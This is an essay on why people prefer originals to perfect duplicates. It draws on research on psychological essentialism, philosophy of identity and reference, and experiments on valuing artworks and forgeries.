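# Why People Value Originals over Perfect Duplicates, and What AI Should Take Those Values to Refer To

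## Originals, duplicates and the idea of a hidden essence

People often want the original and turn down a copy that matches it in every detail. A child refuses a new blanket in place of the old one, a museum takes down a painting that turns out to be a forgery, and a grieving owner does not regard a look-alike dog as the one that died. Psychologists have tried to explain the preference, and philosophers have argued about whether it makes sense.

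In a thought experiment, a machine scans a woman's wedding ring and builds a duplicate that matches it atom for atom, including the inscription and a scratch. The operator tells her which ring is which and asks which one she wants. Presumably she wants the original, even though the duplicate has everything she can see, feel or measure in it.

The psychologist Bruce Hood used nearly the same case in *The essence of things* (2019), written for The Psychologist after the fire at Notre-Dame. Hood said people would not accept an identical ring from the jeweller in exchange for their own, even if they could not tell the two apart. They would accept a repair that replaced a little of the gold, though, and he thinks they would go on accepting repairs until none of the original gold remained. He then supposed, as in the Ship of Theseus puzzle, that the jeweller had saved the gold from every repair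 and recast it as a ring, which raises the question of whether the owner's ring is the one she kept having repaired or the one made from the original gold.

Hood concludes that people believe in a core quality, an essence, over and above the material. This is a little hasty. If he is right about what people would say, the repairs show that an owner is not simply keeping track of atoms. But she may be keeping track of the ring's continuous history, which requires no hidden quality. Hood is also predicting reactions here, whereas other work has collected them. Some of that work uses a conjuring trick to convince pre-schoolers that a machine can copy their toys, as his laboratory explains in The Psychologist.

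### Exactly alike, and one and the same

In what follows, the original is the particular object, animal or person that has the history in question. A perfect duplicate is a second thing that matches the original in every present physical property but has a different history. (Position is an exception, since two rings cannot lie in the same spot.)

The word "same" can refer to two relations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes. Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are more nearly identical than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself. The test for it is Leibniz's Law: if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y. The woman wore one ring at her wedding but not the other, so there are two rings, however alike they are. Philosophers dispute the converse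 principle, that things with all their qualities in common must be one thing. The standard example is Max Black's 1952 description of a universe that contains only two indistinguishable spheres. The ring case does not depend on that dispute, because the two rings have different pasts.

An object can also change a good deal and remain numerically the same object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another. If the machine had copied the ring on the wedding day and the copy had stayed in a drawer, the copy would now look more like the ring as it was that day than the worn original does. Someone who chose by resemblance to the ring she married in would therefore choose the wrong one.

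Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, start with space and time to explain how people tell whether they are seeing the same object. An object cannot be in two places at once, and it moves along a continuous path, so people infer two objects if no path joins two appearances. The duplicate ring has no path back to the wedding. People also judge sameness relative to a concept, such as "animal" or "caterpillar". When a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, it is the same animal but not the same caterpillar. Similarly, a car that goes through a crusher stops being a car at some point, even though its metal follows an unbroken path.

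Babies seem to count two look-alikes as two objects from an early age. Xu and Carey describe an experiment by Spelke and Kestenbaum in which four-month-olds watched an object come out from behind the left-hand screen and go back, and then saw an identical-looking object do the same at the right-hand screen. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenters removed the screens, the babies looked longer at one object than at two, apparently because they had expected two. Valuing a particular object must take more than keeping track of it, and the result gives no reason to think that the babies cared which object was which.

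Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, remarked in passing that it matters to most people that their "gold" wedding ring really is gold and does not just look like it. That concern is about a kind, a category such as gold or tigers. Gilded brass would not satisfy it, but the machine's duplicate would, since it is gold all the way through. The woman who still asks for her own ring has a different concern, about an individual, one particular thing, and an assay cannot tell her which ring is hers.

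### The essence as a placeholder

The best-known psychological theory of hidden natures goes back to Medin and Ortony's *Psychological essentialism* (1989) and was first about kinds of things. As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues summarize it, people act as if a concept had essential properties that determine what belongs in the category and are responsible for its surface features. To someone who thinks this way, a tiger has stripes because of something inside it that makes it a tiger.

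Most people cannot say what the essence is, and the theory does not require them to. Medin and Ortony's essence is a placeholder, meaning that a person can be sure tigers have an essence without being able to describe it. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) observe that when people have to describe it, they mostly defer to zoologists or trust that future research will find the answer. According to Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, people take the essence to be internal, inherent and causally powerful, but know little beyond that. Since people cannot name the essence, researchers have to detect the belief indirectly, for instance by asking children whether a porcupine that now looks like a cactus is still a porcupine.

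Gelman presents psychological essentialism as a claim about what people believe, not about how the world is, and she calls it a cognitive bias. The theory can accurately describe a belief that is false. She cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race will always be more genetically similar than two people of different races, which is wrong. Even animal species, where the belief comes most naturally, have no set of inherent properties that every member shares in identical form; biologists tell species apart by which populations interbreed. So an experiment showing that ring owners believe in an essence would be evidence of what the owners believe, not of whether rings have essences.

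Extending the theory from kinds to individuals is a bigger step than it looks. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe list individuals among the subjects to which psychologists have applied essentialism. Gelman, however, treats the belief that each person has a true self as related to her topic but different from it. For a kind such as water, science fills the placeholder with an inner structure, and the copying machine reproduces inner structure perfectly. An essence that the original ring has and the duplicate lacks therefore cannot be anything like H2O. It must be either something that no physical examination could find or a fact about the ring's past, in which case "essence" may just mean history.

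### Referring to what one cannot identify

If the operator now knocks both rings to the floor and loses track of them, neither the woman nor any jeweller can tell which is which. She will probably still think that one of them is hers. But how can the words "my ring" refer to one ring and not the other when nothing she knows would identify it?

Putnam's story of Twin Earth supplies part of the answer. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes and oceans contain a compound whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain. The story is set in 1750, when chemists on neither planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth with exactly the same appearance, feelings and thoughts, and each man calls his local liquid "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word still applies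 to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, because a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff he and his neighbours have been calling "water". It may take a great deal of science to find out what counts as the same liquid. What the word applies to therefore depends partly on what is in the lakes, which the speaker may not know.

What a word refers to also depends on other people. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he could rely on others in his community who knew the difference.

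Saul Kripke made a similar case for names in lectures he gave in 1970. In *Naming and Necessity*, he points out that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something of the kind can still use the name to talk about him, even though that description fits thousands of people. This holds even when the description is false. Many people have heard just one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If a name stood for whoever fits the description, people who say "Gödel" would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks it plain that they have been talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him. A chain of speakers ties the name to the man. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name travels "from link to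 link" until it reaches people who never met him.

The ring fits this picture well. The woman means one particular ring because it is the one she put on and took off for years, and this remains true even though, since the accident, no one can tell which ring that is. She may also be wrong about why the ring matters (she may believe, say, that some trace of her husband has soaked into the metal) and still be thinking about that ring. It is harder to say whether the *value* she places on the ring can also be about something she misdescribes. An AI system that she asked to look after the things she cares about would need an answer.

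Ordinary speakers are less decided about Twin Earth than Putnam was. Tobia and colleagues gave 600 people online a story about water, gold or tigers and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. Of those who read about a liquid that looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical structure, 25 per cent said that it was not water and 21 per cent said that it was. The other 54 per cent said that there is a sense in which it is water and a sense in which it is not. Among those who read about gold, 68 per cent gave this mixed answer, as did 42 per cent of those who read about tigers. The researchers infer that people have two criteria for such kinds, one for surface features and one for deeper causes. Much of Putnam's point survives, because people who give the mixed answer still treat hidden composition as relevant to what a thing is. The results are harder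 to reconcile with the assumption that every word really refers to exactly one thing. The experiment was about kinds, and Kripke's argument about names for individuals does not depend on it.

### Value for its own sake

A wedding ring can have instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else, such as getting money or remembering the wedding. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes final value as the value a thing has for its own sake. If the ring's value were entirely instrumental and its duplicate did every job equally well, the ring would be fungible, meaning that another of the same sort could replace it without loss.

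On a traditional argument, the duplicate must match the original in final value as well. Philosophers who follow G. E. Moore call a thing intrinsically valuable if its value depends on its internal properties, and the tradition equated this with final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The two rings have the same internal properties, so on this view they must have the same final value, and the woman has no reason based on final value to prefer hers.

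The argument fails if something can have final value without having intrinsic value. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard held that whether something is good as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its goodness is intrinsic or extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count her among several philosophers who believe that some final values are not intrinsic. If these philosophers are right, a ring could be valuable for its own sake because somebody wore it at their wedding, and the duplicate would lack that value. The woman's preference could then be justified, but showing that her ring has such value needs a separate argument.

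### Two questions about the preference

Why do people prefer originals, and what standing does the preference have once the explanation is in?

There are three explanations for why people prefer originals, and more than one could be true of the same person. The essence explanation is that people treat the original as having a hidden quality, sometimes one it acquired through touch. Replying to the psychologist Paul Bloom in Boston Review, Hood gave the example of a polystyrene cup that people would treat like any other until they learned it was the last one Elvis Presley drank from. The historical explanation is that people value what happened to the object or what somebody achieved in making it, and a copy, however good, has a different past. The deflationary explanation is that ordinary motives, such as resale price, status, memories and learned associations, are enough to account for the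 preference.

Some think the preference for originals rests on a mistake that people would do well to correct. Others think it is reasonable to care about one particular thing with its own past, and that other people should respect this.

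## The view that people track a hidden essence

Psychologists who favour the essence explanation usually start with animals, where the evidence is best. A child who thinks that a raccoon dyed to look like a skunk is still a raccoon must be judging by something other than looks. Susan Gelman has spent four decades studying this kind of thinking in children, mostly about kinds of things. Bruce Hood, Paul Bloom and George Newman have applied the same idea to individual things, such as wedding rings and celebrities' clothes. Their argument about individual things depends heavily on the experiments about kinds, so this section covers those experiments first.

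### Surgery on a raccoon

The psychologist Frank Keil reported the best-known experiments in a 1989 book. He showed children between about five and ten a picture of an animal, told them how doctors had operated on it, and showed them a picture of the result. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, reused several of his stories in slightly shortened form. In one, the doctors shave off some of a raccoon's fur and use it to fluff up the tail. They dye the animal black, bleach a white stripe down its back and sew in a sac of something smelly. The child is then asked whether it is a raccoon or a skunk, and why.

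Keil told the same sort of story about artefacts. *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, from the laboratory-video publisher JoVE, mentions a tyre that becomes a shoe. In JoVE's script for another story, the doctors saw off a coffee pot's handle, spout and base, seal the holes, add a flat metal bottom and a little stick, cut a window and pour in bird food. The question is whether the object is now a coffee pot or a bird feeder.

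An answer scored 1 if the child thought the thing had changed kind, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child thought it had stayed the same kind. The table gives Keil's averages, which Asplin estimated from his graphs, and the averages from her own rerun.

| Study | Group | Animals and plants | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | about 5½ years | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil | about 7½ years | 2.5 | 1.2 |
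| Keil | nearly 10 years | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin | 7 years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asplin | 10 years | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Asplin | adults | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Keil's result is interesting because the ten-year-olds treated artefacts differently from animals. If they had simply disliked saying that a thing had turned into something else, or had thought that the first name they heard was the right one, they would also have insisted that the bird feeder was still a coffee pot. They seem to have thought that a bird feeder is whatever looks and works like one, but that a raccoon has something about it that the surgery did not change.

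Asplin's numbers are much lower than Keil's. Her interviewer did not know the hypotheses and kept to a fixed script, and even the adults were closer on average to "it has changed" than to "it is still a raccoon". By her account, Keil's interviewers knew what he expected, challenged the children's answers and often told them what kind of babies the animal had. That may have pushed children towards the answer he expected, or it may have made them think harder, in which case his figures are the better guide to what they believed. We can't tell which from her data, and she had only 15 people in each age group. But she too found that the gap between natural things and artefacts widens as people get older.

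Her participants also did better when she asked about offspring. On the same three-point scale, adults averaged 2.27 for the familiar animals and plants when asked what kind of young or seedlings these would produce. Eight of the 45 participants consistently said that the thing had changed kind but that its offspring would be of the old kind. It is unclear what these people thought a skunk was, but perhaps they just found it natural to call an animal a skunk if it looked like one.

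Another part of the rerun gives essentialism more support. Asplin included animals her participants had probably never heard of, such as the hoatzin, a jungle bird that the doctors made into a goose. Participants treated these much as they treated raccoons and tigers. Someone who has only just heard of hoatzins cannot know what is inside one, so those who said it was still a hoatzin were presumably relying on a general assumption about animals, as we would expect if the essence is a placeholder.

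### Removed insides and switched babies

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, thought Keil had made the task too hard for young children. Keil had them choose between two identities while looking at a picture of a skunk, and he never changed an animal's insides while leaving the outside alone. So Gelman and Wellman asked 31 four- and five-year-olds simpler questions. They asked whether a dog would still be a dog, and could still bark and eat dog food, if someone took out its blood and bones and left only the outside. They also asked what would happen if someone took off the fur instead.

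For seven things whose insides matter, the children said 72 per cent of the time that removing the insides changed what the thing was, and 35 per cent of the time that removing the outside did. They said the thing could no longer do what it normally does 92 per cent of the time when the insides were removed, and 29 per cent when the outside was. They did not say this about everything, and mostly thought that a jar of jam was still a jar after the jam was taken out.

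This shows that four-year-olds look past the surface, which many psychologists had doubted. It is weaker evidence that they believe in essences, because the seven things included a car, a book and a pencil. A child can know that a car needs its motor to run without believing that cars have a hidden nature. Gelman and Wellman distinguish insides, which anyone could see by opening the object, from essences, which people generally never observe.

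Their next experiment bears more directly on essences. They told 25 children aged four and five about Edith, a newborn calf who went to live on a pig farm, where the pigs looked after her and she never saw another cow. They then asked whether the grown Edith said "moo" or "oink", and whether her tail was straight or curly. For physical features such as the tail, children chose the answer that fitted the animal's birth species, rather than the species that raised it, 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They did so even more often for behaviour.

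The children had heard the word "cow" and may have been reciting what they knew about cows, so Gelman and Wellman asked 12 other four-year-olds what the animals were like as babies. These children said the babies had the physical features only 40 per cent of the time, so the children in the main experiment apparently expected features to develop that were not there yet. The check gives less support to the behaviour answers, because the children thought 87 per cent of the behaviours were already present in the babies, and a child who thinks a newborn calf moos only has to expect it to continue.

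A version with seeds avoided the species name. The experimenters showed children "a seed that came from an apple", said that someone had planted it in a flowerpot, and asked what came up. Children aged about four and three-quarters to five and a half chose the parent plant for six of the seven seeds on average. Younger four-year-olds were at chance as a group, although seven of the 12 were right nearly every time and the other five were wrong nearly every time. Gelman and Wellman suspect that those five had not yet learned what seeds are.

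These experiments are good for their purpose, but they are limited as evidence about originals because they don't separate a thing's inner nature from its history. The seed came from an apple, and Edith had a cow for a mother as well as cow insides. A child who reasons "it came from an apple, so it will grow into an apple tree" might be thinking of something hidden in the seed or might just be going by where it came from. Inner nature and history nearly always go together in plants and animals, but a ring and its atom-for-atom duplicate are the same inside and have different histories.

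According to Gelman, studies around the world consistently find that people essentialize animal kinds, even though children in different places learn about animals in very different ways. People vary more in what they take the essence to be. In *Folkbiological reasoning from a cross-cultural developmental perspective*, Waxman, Medin and Ross gave a task about adopted animals to children and adults in four North American communities. Menominee children were more likely than the others to think that blood carries an animal's nature. Gelman also reports a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues compared children aged three to six in China and the United States. With age, the American children increasingly judged features to be inborn and fixed, while the Chinese children increasingly judged members of a category to be alike.

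That last result suggests that "essentialism" may be several beliefs that need not develop together. Gelman grants this. Researchers disagree about how many components essentialism has, and children who essentialize on one task may not do so on another. For example, six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change.

### From "skunk" to "my blanket"

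The argument extends a claim about kinds to individual objects. People assume from an early age that something hidden, rather than its looks, makes an animal a skunk, even though they don't know what the hidden thing is. They may well think about blankets in the same way. A copy with the right colour, smell and frayed corner would then still lack whatever makes a blanket *mine*. The argument is attractive partly because a single habit of mind would explain both why children resist calling a raccoon a skunk when it has been made to look like one and why they refuse a duplicate of their own blanket.

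However, all members of a kind share its essence, so that essence cannot be a reason to prefer one member to another. Every skunk has whatever makes it a skunk, and both of the woman's rings are gold. The essentialist can explain her preference for one ring only by supposing that people also believe in a second sort of essence, which belongs to one individual and which even a perfect copy would lack. The experiments on raccoons and calves do not test for that belief.

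Keil's artefact results make the step harder still. The originals that people treasure are often artefacts, such as blankets, rings, paintings and clothes, and the children in his studies treated artefacts as having no hidden nature. It seems right that a coffee pot might lack the essence of a coffee pot and still have an essence as an individual. Suppose the coffee pot had belonged to the child's grandmother. The child could say without contradiction that it is now a bird feeder and also that it is Grandma's old coffee pot. But if a child can believe that an object has changed kind and is still the same individual, evidence about one of these beliefs is a poor guide to the other.

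Gelman's account of what underlies essentialism also gives the step little support. She suggests that people take categories to be real in the way that individuals are, so that the category of dogs, like Fido, exists whatever anyone thinks. On this account, people already treat Fido as a particular dog before they think of dogs as having an essence. To do so, they need some way of telling Fido from other dogs, and following him through space and time would be enough.

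So the analogy gives a fairly modest reason to look for belief in individual essences. Better evidence has to come from experiments about particular objects and animals, such as celebrities' possessions and a hamster that a machine appears to copy. Some other evidence falls between the analogy and these experiments.

### Hearts and blood

If people think that a person's character comes from something inside the body, they might expect an organ transplant to transfer some of the donor's character to the recipient.

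Meyer, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Essentialist Beliefs About Bodily Transplants in the United States and India*, asked people in both countries how a transplant would affect the recipient. Respondents in both accepted that a donor's personality, behaviour and even luck could pass to the recipient. Princeton University's *It matters where it comes from* (2013) reports that the study had 696 participants and that people preferred a donor whose personality or behaviour was like their own. The researchers had thought blood transfusions would seem too routine to have much effect, but people expected personality changes just as strong from blood as from a heart.

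Children reason in a similar way. In the two studies in *My Heart Made Me Do It*, four- to seven-year-olds predicted what would happen if someone traded hearts with another individual or, in a control condition, traded money. They expected more of the donor's attributes to come with the heart than with the money, which shows that they did not think just any exchange makes people more alike.

These findings apply the essence view more directly to individuals than Keil's work does. The respondents located a particular donor's character in a hidden part of the body that can be transferred. Someone who believes this could easily think that some of a person's character might also get into a sweater.

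But the respondents thought a transplant could pass on a quality such as meanness or luck, which many people share. A recipient who becomes a little meaner has not received the thing that made the donor that particular person, if there is such a thing. The studies also did not compare the donor's heart with an atom-for-atom copy, which is the comparison that matters most here. If people expected the copy to pass on the donor's character just as well, they would be treating the essence as a physical ingredient that can be copied, and it would give no reason to prefer originals. If they expected only the donor's own heart to do so, the essentialist would have a much stronger case, although a belief about the heart's past could also produce that answer.

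### Whether people need an essence at all

Several critics think that even the evidence about kinds has a simpler explanation. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that people believe something about being a raccoon causes raccoons to have ringed tails and raccoon babies, but need not also believe that this something is an essence. *Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) calls this the minimalist hypothesis. Dyeing an animal does not stop it being a raccoon, so a child who accepts the causal law will expect raccoon babies after the surgery, even without believing in a hidden ingredient.

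Meyer and colleagues count beliefs about transplants as evidence against the strongest version of minimalism. In their research, people expected someone with a pig's heart to act more like a pig, even while denying that the person would become a pig. If people thought that pig-like behaviour came only from being a pig, they should have expected no change. People seem to think that something in the heart causes the behaviour, whether or not its new owner is a pig. A weaker version of minimalism, on which people have causal beliefs about organs as well as about kinds, could probably accommodate this finding.

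If Strevens is right, the step from kinds to individuals is much less plausible. Being a raccoon explains a lot about how an animal looks and behaves, and does so for millions of animals, whereas being *my* blanket does not explain why the blanket is blue or soft. If the raccoon experiments show only that people believe in causal laws about kinds, they have no belief in a hidden ingredient to extend to a blanket.

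Barbara Malt's 1994 objection concerns what people call things. If H2O is the essence of water, people should call a liquid "water" when they think it is mostly H2O. But according to Tobia and colleagues, people in her study judged tea to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, although presumably salt water counts as water and tea does not. Hampton and colleagues add that in Malt's work a liquid's origin and use also mattered to whether people would call it water.

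An essentialist can fairly reply that people don't choose names only to describe what something is made of. People say "tea" because it is more informative than "water", and someone who says "that's not water, it's tea" would hardly deny that the cup contains water. But this defence makes the other experiments harder to interpret. If people often choose names for convenience, then Keil's question of whether to call the animal a raccoon or a skunk is also partly a question about names. Children who said "skunk" may still have believed in raccoon essences, and children who said "raccoon" may have been following a rule about what to call animals after surgery.

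The most troubling results for a strict essentialist come from adults. In the late 1980s, the psychologist Lance Rips asked people about creatures that changed more drastically than Keil's raccoon. Hampton and colleagues later wrote shorter versions of his stories. In one, a creature looks and acts just like a hummingbird until toxic contamination makes it look and act just like a bee, but its offspring look and act like hummingbirds. Participants were asked whether the changed creature was more likely to be a hummingbird or a bee.

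Rips had found average answers near the middle of the scale, and psychologists widely cited his study as evidence for essentialism. When Hampton and colleagues gave their versions to 32 students at Princeton, the average was again near the middle, but few individual students' answers were. Twenty consistently kept the creature in its original category and 12 consistently moved it to the new one. These students had also rated how typical the creature was of each category, which may have encouraged them to answer the two questions differently. In a second experiment, each student got only one kind of question, and only 8 of the 32 who judged category membership answered like essentialists.

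The researchers then asked 46 students at the University of Georgia to classify each creature both before and after it changed, expecting this to make them reluctant to say that it had changed category. Instead, 37 consistently went by appearance and behaviour, and only 6 showed any essentialist pattern. Of another 47 students, whose stories did not mention offspring, 46 went by appearance and behaviour. Hampton and colleagues could not fully explain why the numbers differed so much from those in their first experiment, but they mention that the students came from a different university and did the task on a computer.

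An essentialist can answer that Rips's creatures are a bad test. Keil's surgeons worked on the surface, whereas contamination gets inside the animal and changes how it behaves, so someone who believes in hidden causes could reasonably conclude that those causes have changed too. Hampton and colleagues largely agree. Ten of the 12 Princeton students who moved the creature to its new category mentioned offspring or other deeper considerations at least some of the time. One argued that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe-like creature without one was more likely to be a camel. The researchers favour the explanation that people classify animals by a whole system of connected inner causes, which the researchers call causal homeostasis. They acknowledge that this explanation resembles a looser form of essentialism that Gelman has defended.

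So their results count against the idea that most people believe in an unchangeable essence, but not against the idea that people believe in hidden causes. A belief in hidden causes is enough for Gelman's work on kinds, but it is less useful for explaining why people prefer originals, since a perfect duplicate has the same inner causes.

Tobia and colleagues would say that the dispute has lasted so long because each side is right about one of the criteria people use. In a follow-up to their Twin Earth study, 182 people rated two statements separately on a seven-point scale. When the Twin Earth substance or animal looked and behaved like the familiar one, they leaned towards agreeing that in a sense it was the real thing (4.73 on average) and also that in a sense it was not truly the real thing (4.39). Both averages are a little above the midpoint of 4, so the ambivalence is mild.

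The criterion people apply depends partly on the setting. The researchers described salmon genetically altered to grow all year round, which nobody outside a laboratory could distinguish from ordinary salmon. People were readier to agree that these were salmon when the story was about selling fish at a farmers' market than when it was about fish for laboratory tests. The result was the same among 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

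An essentialist can accept all of this, because one of the two criteria is still hidden. Tobia and colleagues did not ask about individuals, but the same split may well appear there. If a thief took the woman's ring and her insurer sent her the perfect duplicate, she might say that she had her ring back in one sense but not in another. Asking her whether the duplicate is "truly" her ring would not reveal whether she had a hidden quality in mind or only the stolen ring's past.

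## The view that people value an achievement: artworks and forgeries

A ring's past is mostly what happened to it. A painting's past also includes the artist's success in making it, and some philosophers and psychologists think people value an original artwork for that achievement. Even an exact copy is the result of something easier that somebody did later.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced in the Burlington Magazine that he had found an unknown Vermeer, *The Disciples at Emmaus*. He was inclined to call it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft", and a museum in Rotterdam soon hung it. Han van Meegeren, a Dutchman in his forties, had really painted it, and he went on to sell more of his pictures as Vermeers. One of them, *Christ with the Woman Taken in Adultery*, became Hermann Goering's prized possession, according to The Creativity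 Post's *Does It Matter If a Painting is Fake?* After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He said in his defence that he had painted it himself, and he painted another "Vermeer" in custody to show that he could.

Jarrett (2012) writes in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* that the value of *The Disciples* plummeted overnight. People also thought less of how it looked. Later critics pointed to the heavy eyelids and to faces that resemble 1930s film stars, and it is now hard to see how anybody mistook it for a Vermeer.

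The canvas was the same before and after the confession, so people must have been reacting to what they now believed about its maker. People can also make the opposite mistake. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a street stall in New York that sold two canvases for $30 each to buyers who didn't know the graffiti artist Banksy had painted them. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market.

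The van Meegeren case is weaker evidence about duplicates than it looks. *The Disciples* is not a copy of another painting, so there was no original for people to prefer. Van Meegeren gave a new picture a false history, whereas the operator of the ring-copying machine tells the owner which ring is which. The critics also had other reasons to turn against the picture, since van Meegeren had lied to them and made them look foolish.

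### What a forgery lacks

Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that nothing is aesthetically wrong with *The Disciples*. If it was beautiful in 1937, it was still beautiful in 1945, and Lessing thought critics who said otherwise were being snobbish. He argued that the picture lacks originality because Vermeer had worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren took it over nearly three hundred years later, when doing so was no longer an innovation. He did not mean that van Meegeren had stolen the composition. Originality in Lessing's sense depends on what other artists have already done, so nobody can judge it from the canvas alone.

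Nelson Goodman doubted that a work's looks can be separated so neatly from its history. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he imagined having a Rembrandt and an excellent copy in front of him and being unable to tell them apart. He thought that knowing which was which would still make an aesthetic difference, because it would be evidence that he might learn to see a difference and a reason to practise looking for one. Van Meegeren's forgeries are a good example. As long as experts counted *The Disciples* as a Vermeer, it shaped their idea of what a Vermeer looks like, which made the next forgery easier to accept. Once they had grouped the forgeries separately, even amateurs could tell them from the Vermeers.

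This seems right about van Meegeren, but it doesn't apply to the woman with two rings, because her rings match atom for atom and there is no difference for her to learn to see. Goodman could fairly reply that people can never know that a real copy matches its original this exactly, but the thought experiment stipulates that the rings do.

Denis Dutton made achievement central to how people value art. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) summarizes his view that people evaluate even a painting as the end point of a performance. In Dutton's example, a listener is thrilled by a recording of a pianist playing Liszt, then learns that an engineer sped it up. The sound is the same, but the pianist never did what the listener admired. *The Disciples* similarly misled people about what somebody had accomplished. If Dutton is right, a critic could think less of the picture after the confession without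 being a snob.

Gregory Currie held that a perfect copy has the same aesthetic value as the original. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* (Bertamini and Blakemore, 2019) reports his claim that two paintings differ in an aesthetically relevant way only if people can perceive a difference between them. He set forgery and deception aside.

*The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020) also cites Currie for the idea that one work can be artistically better than another just because it is a greater achievement. This idea is compatible with the claims that may make him sound like an opponent of the achievement view, if the achievement belongs to the work and not to one particular canvas. A reader can appreciate what Dickens achieved without holding his manuscript. If paintings are like novels in this respect, a perfect copy of Vermeer's *View of Delft* lets people appreciate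 what Vermeer achieved, and someone who cares only about achievement has no reason to travel to see the original.

The achievement view explains very well why people think less of a forgery, but it has serious difficulty explaining why they would turn down a perfect duplicate that is honestly presented as one. A follower of Dutton can reply that Vermeer actually produced the original, while the duplicate only gives people information about it. That is true, but it means that people value a connection with Vermeer's act as well as the act itself.

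### Whether people treat paintings like novels

Some evidence suggests that lay people partly agree with Currie. Marsh and Hick (2014), in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, asked 62 people to imagine being a villain who wants to destroy a work so that nobody can ever experience it again. For the *Mona Lisa* and Michelangelo's *David*, only about 10 per cent said destroying the original would be enough, compared with 3 per cent for novels, plays, poems and music. About half said the villain would also have to get rid of every copy, every photograph and everyone's memories.

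In a second experiment, with 32 people, nearly everyone thought that a novel or a song still existed after its original manuscript was gone, but far fewer said the same of the painting and the sculpture. Marsh and Hick point out that the artist's physical contact with the object does not predict this difference between visual art and other works, because Shakespeare presumably worked on his manuscripts as intensely as Monet did on his canvases. The greatness of the achievement does not predict it either.

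Bertamini and Blakemore asked 246 people, many of them probably psychology students and their friends and relatives, to imagine travelling to see a painting they loved but being unable to see it directly. If the museum offered a perfect printed reproduction instead, 49 per cent would not consider it at any price and 14 per cent would pay for a full ticket. People liked the reproduction a little better than a live video of the original painting.

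Currie's view has more support from studies in which people look at pictures. Bertamini and Blakemore describe a study at the Metropolitan Museum in New York in which visitors gave largely similar ratings to nine paintings whether they saw the originals, slides or images on a computer. *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* describes the overall effect of seeing the genuine work as modest and uneven, although the effect seems larger when researchers measure emotional responses than when they ask whether people like the picture. Much of the preference for originals apparently comes from knowing that they are originals, and fairly little from seeing anything special in them.

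The philosopher Jesse Prinz has suggested that if the *Mona Lisa* burned, people might rather see the ashes than a copy. If he is right, achievement cannot be the whole explanation, because the copy would show what Leonardo managed to do and the ashes would not.

### Copies, coincidences and the artist's hand

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom investigated which facts about how a work was made matter to people. Their five experiments all used hypothetical stories in which a second object matches or closely resembles the first.

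In one experiment that Jarrett describes, researchers showed 180 people two paintings of the same covered bridge and asked what each was worth. An artist called Jim Rilko had painted both, but the researchers told half the participants that two artists had happened to paint the same scene. They told the other half that one artist had seen the other's painting and decided to copy it. Everyone was told that there was only one of each painting. Participants who thought the resemblance was a coincidence gave the two paintings similar values, but those who thought one was a copy valued the copy especially low and the original especially high.

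This is the best evidence in the paper for the achievement view. In both stories each painter painted his own canvas, so a belief about touch would not predict the difference. Scarcity does not predict it either. The stories varied in whether the second painter had come up with the picture himself. A copyist who can reproduce a painting may be just as skilful as its first painter, but participants still seemed to want invention as well as skill.

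Other experiments suggest that people value something besides invention. Newman reports that participants valued an authorized reproduction much more if the artist had made it himself than if his assistant had. An artist who reproduces his own painting is not inventing it again, so on a simple version of the achievement view it should hardly matter who makes the copy. The researchers did not find this pattern for comparable objects that weren't art. Newman thinks the difference reflects contagion, the belief that a person's special quality passes into things through contact.

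The final experiment asked 256 people about a sculptor who made a bronze sculpture or a craftsman who made a piece of furniture. Some read that the maker worked with his hands, others that he relied on machinery. Participants valued the sculpture much more highly when the sculptor's work was hands-on, but this made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. Newman says he and Bloom found this effect of contact while holding total effort constant. The effect was also much larger when the sculptor had made one original than when he had made a hundred.

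The experiments don show what percentage of the value comes from performance and what percentage from contact, because they varied the two in different stories. The paper concludes only that both are key factors. The coincidence experiment is fairly clear evidence that performance matters, and the assistant experiment is evidence that contact, or something close to it, does too. The sculpture experiment is harder to interpret. A sculptor who shapes the bronze by hand touches it more, but he also does more of the work himself and has closer control over the result, even if a colleague with machinery works just as many hours. To isolate contact, an experimenter would need a story in which the sculptor touches a finished piece without changing it.

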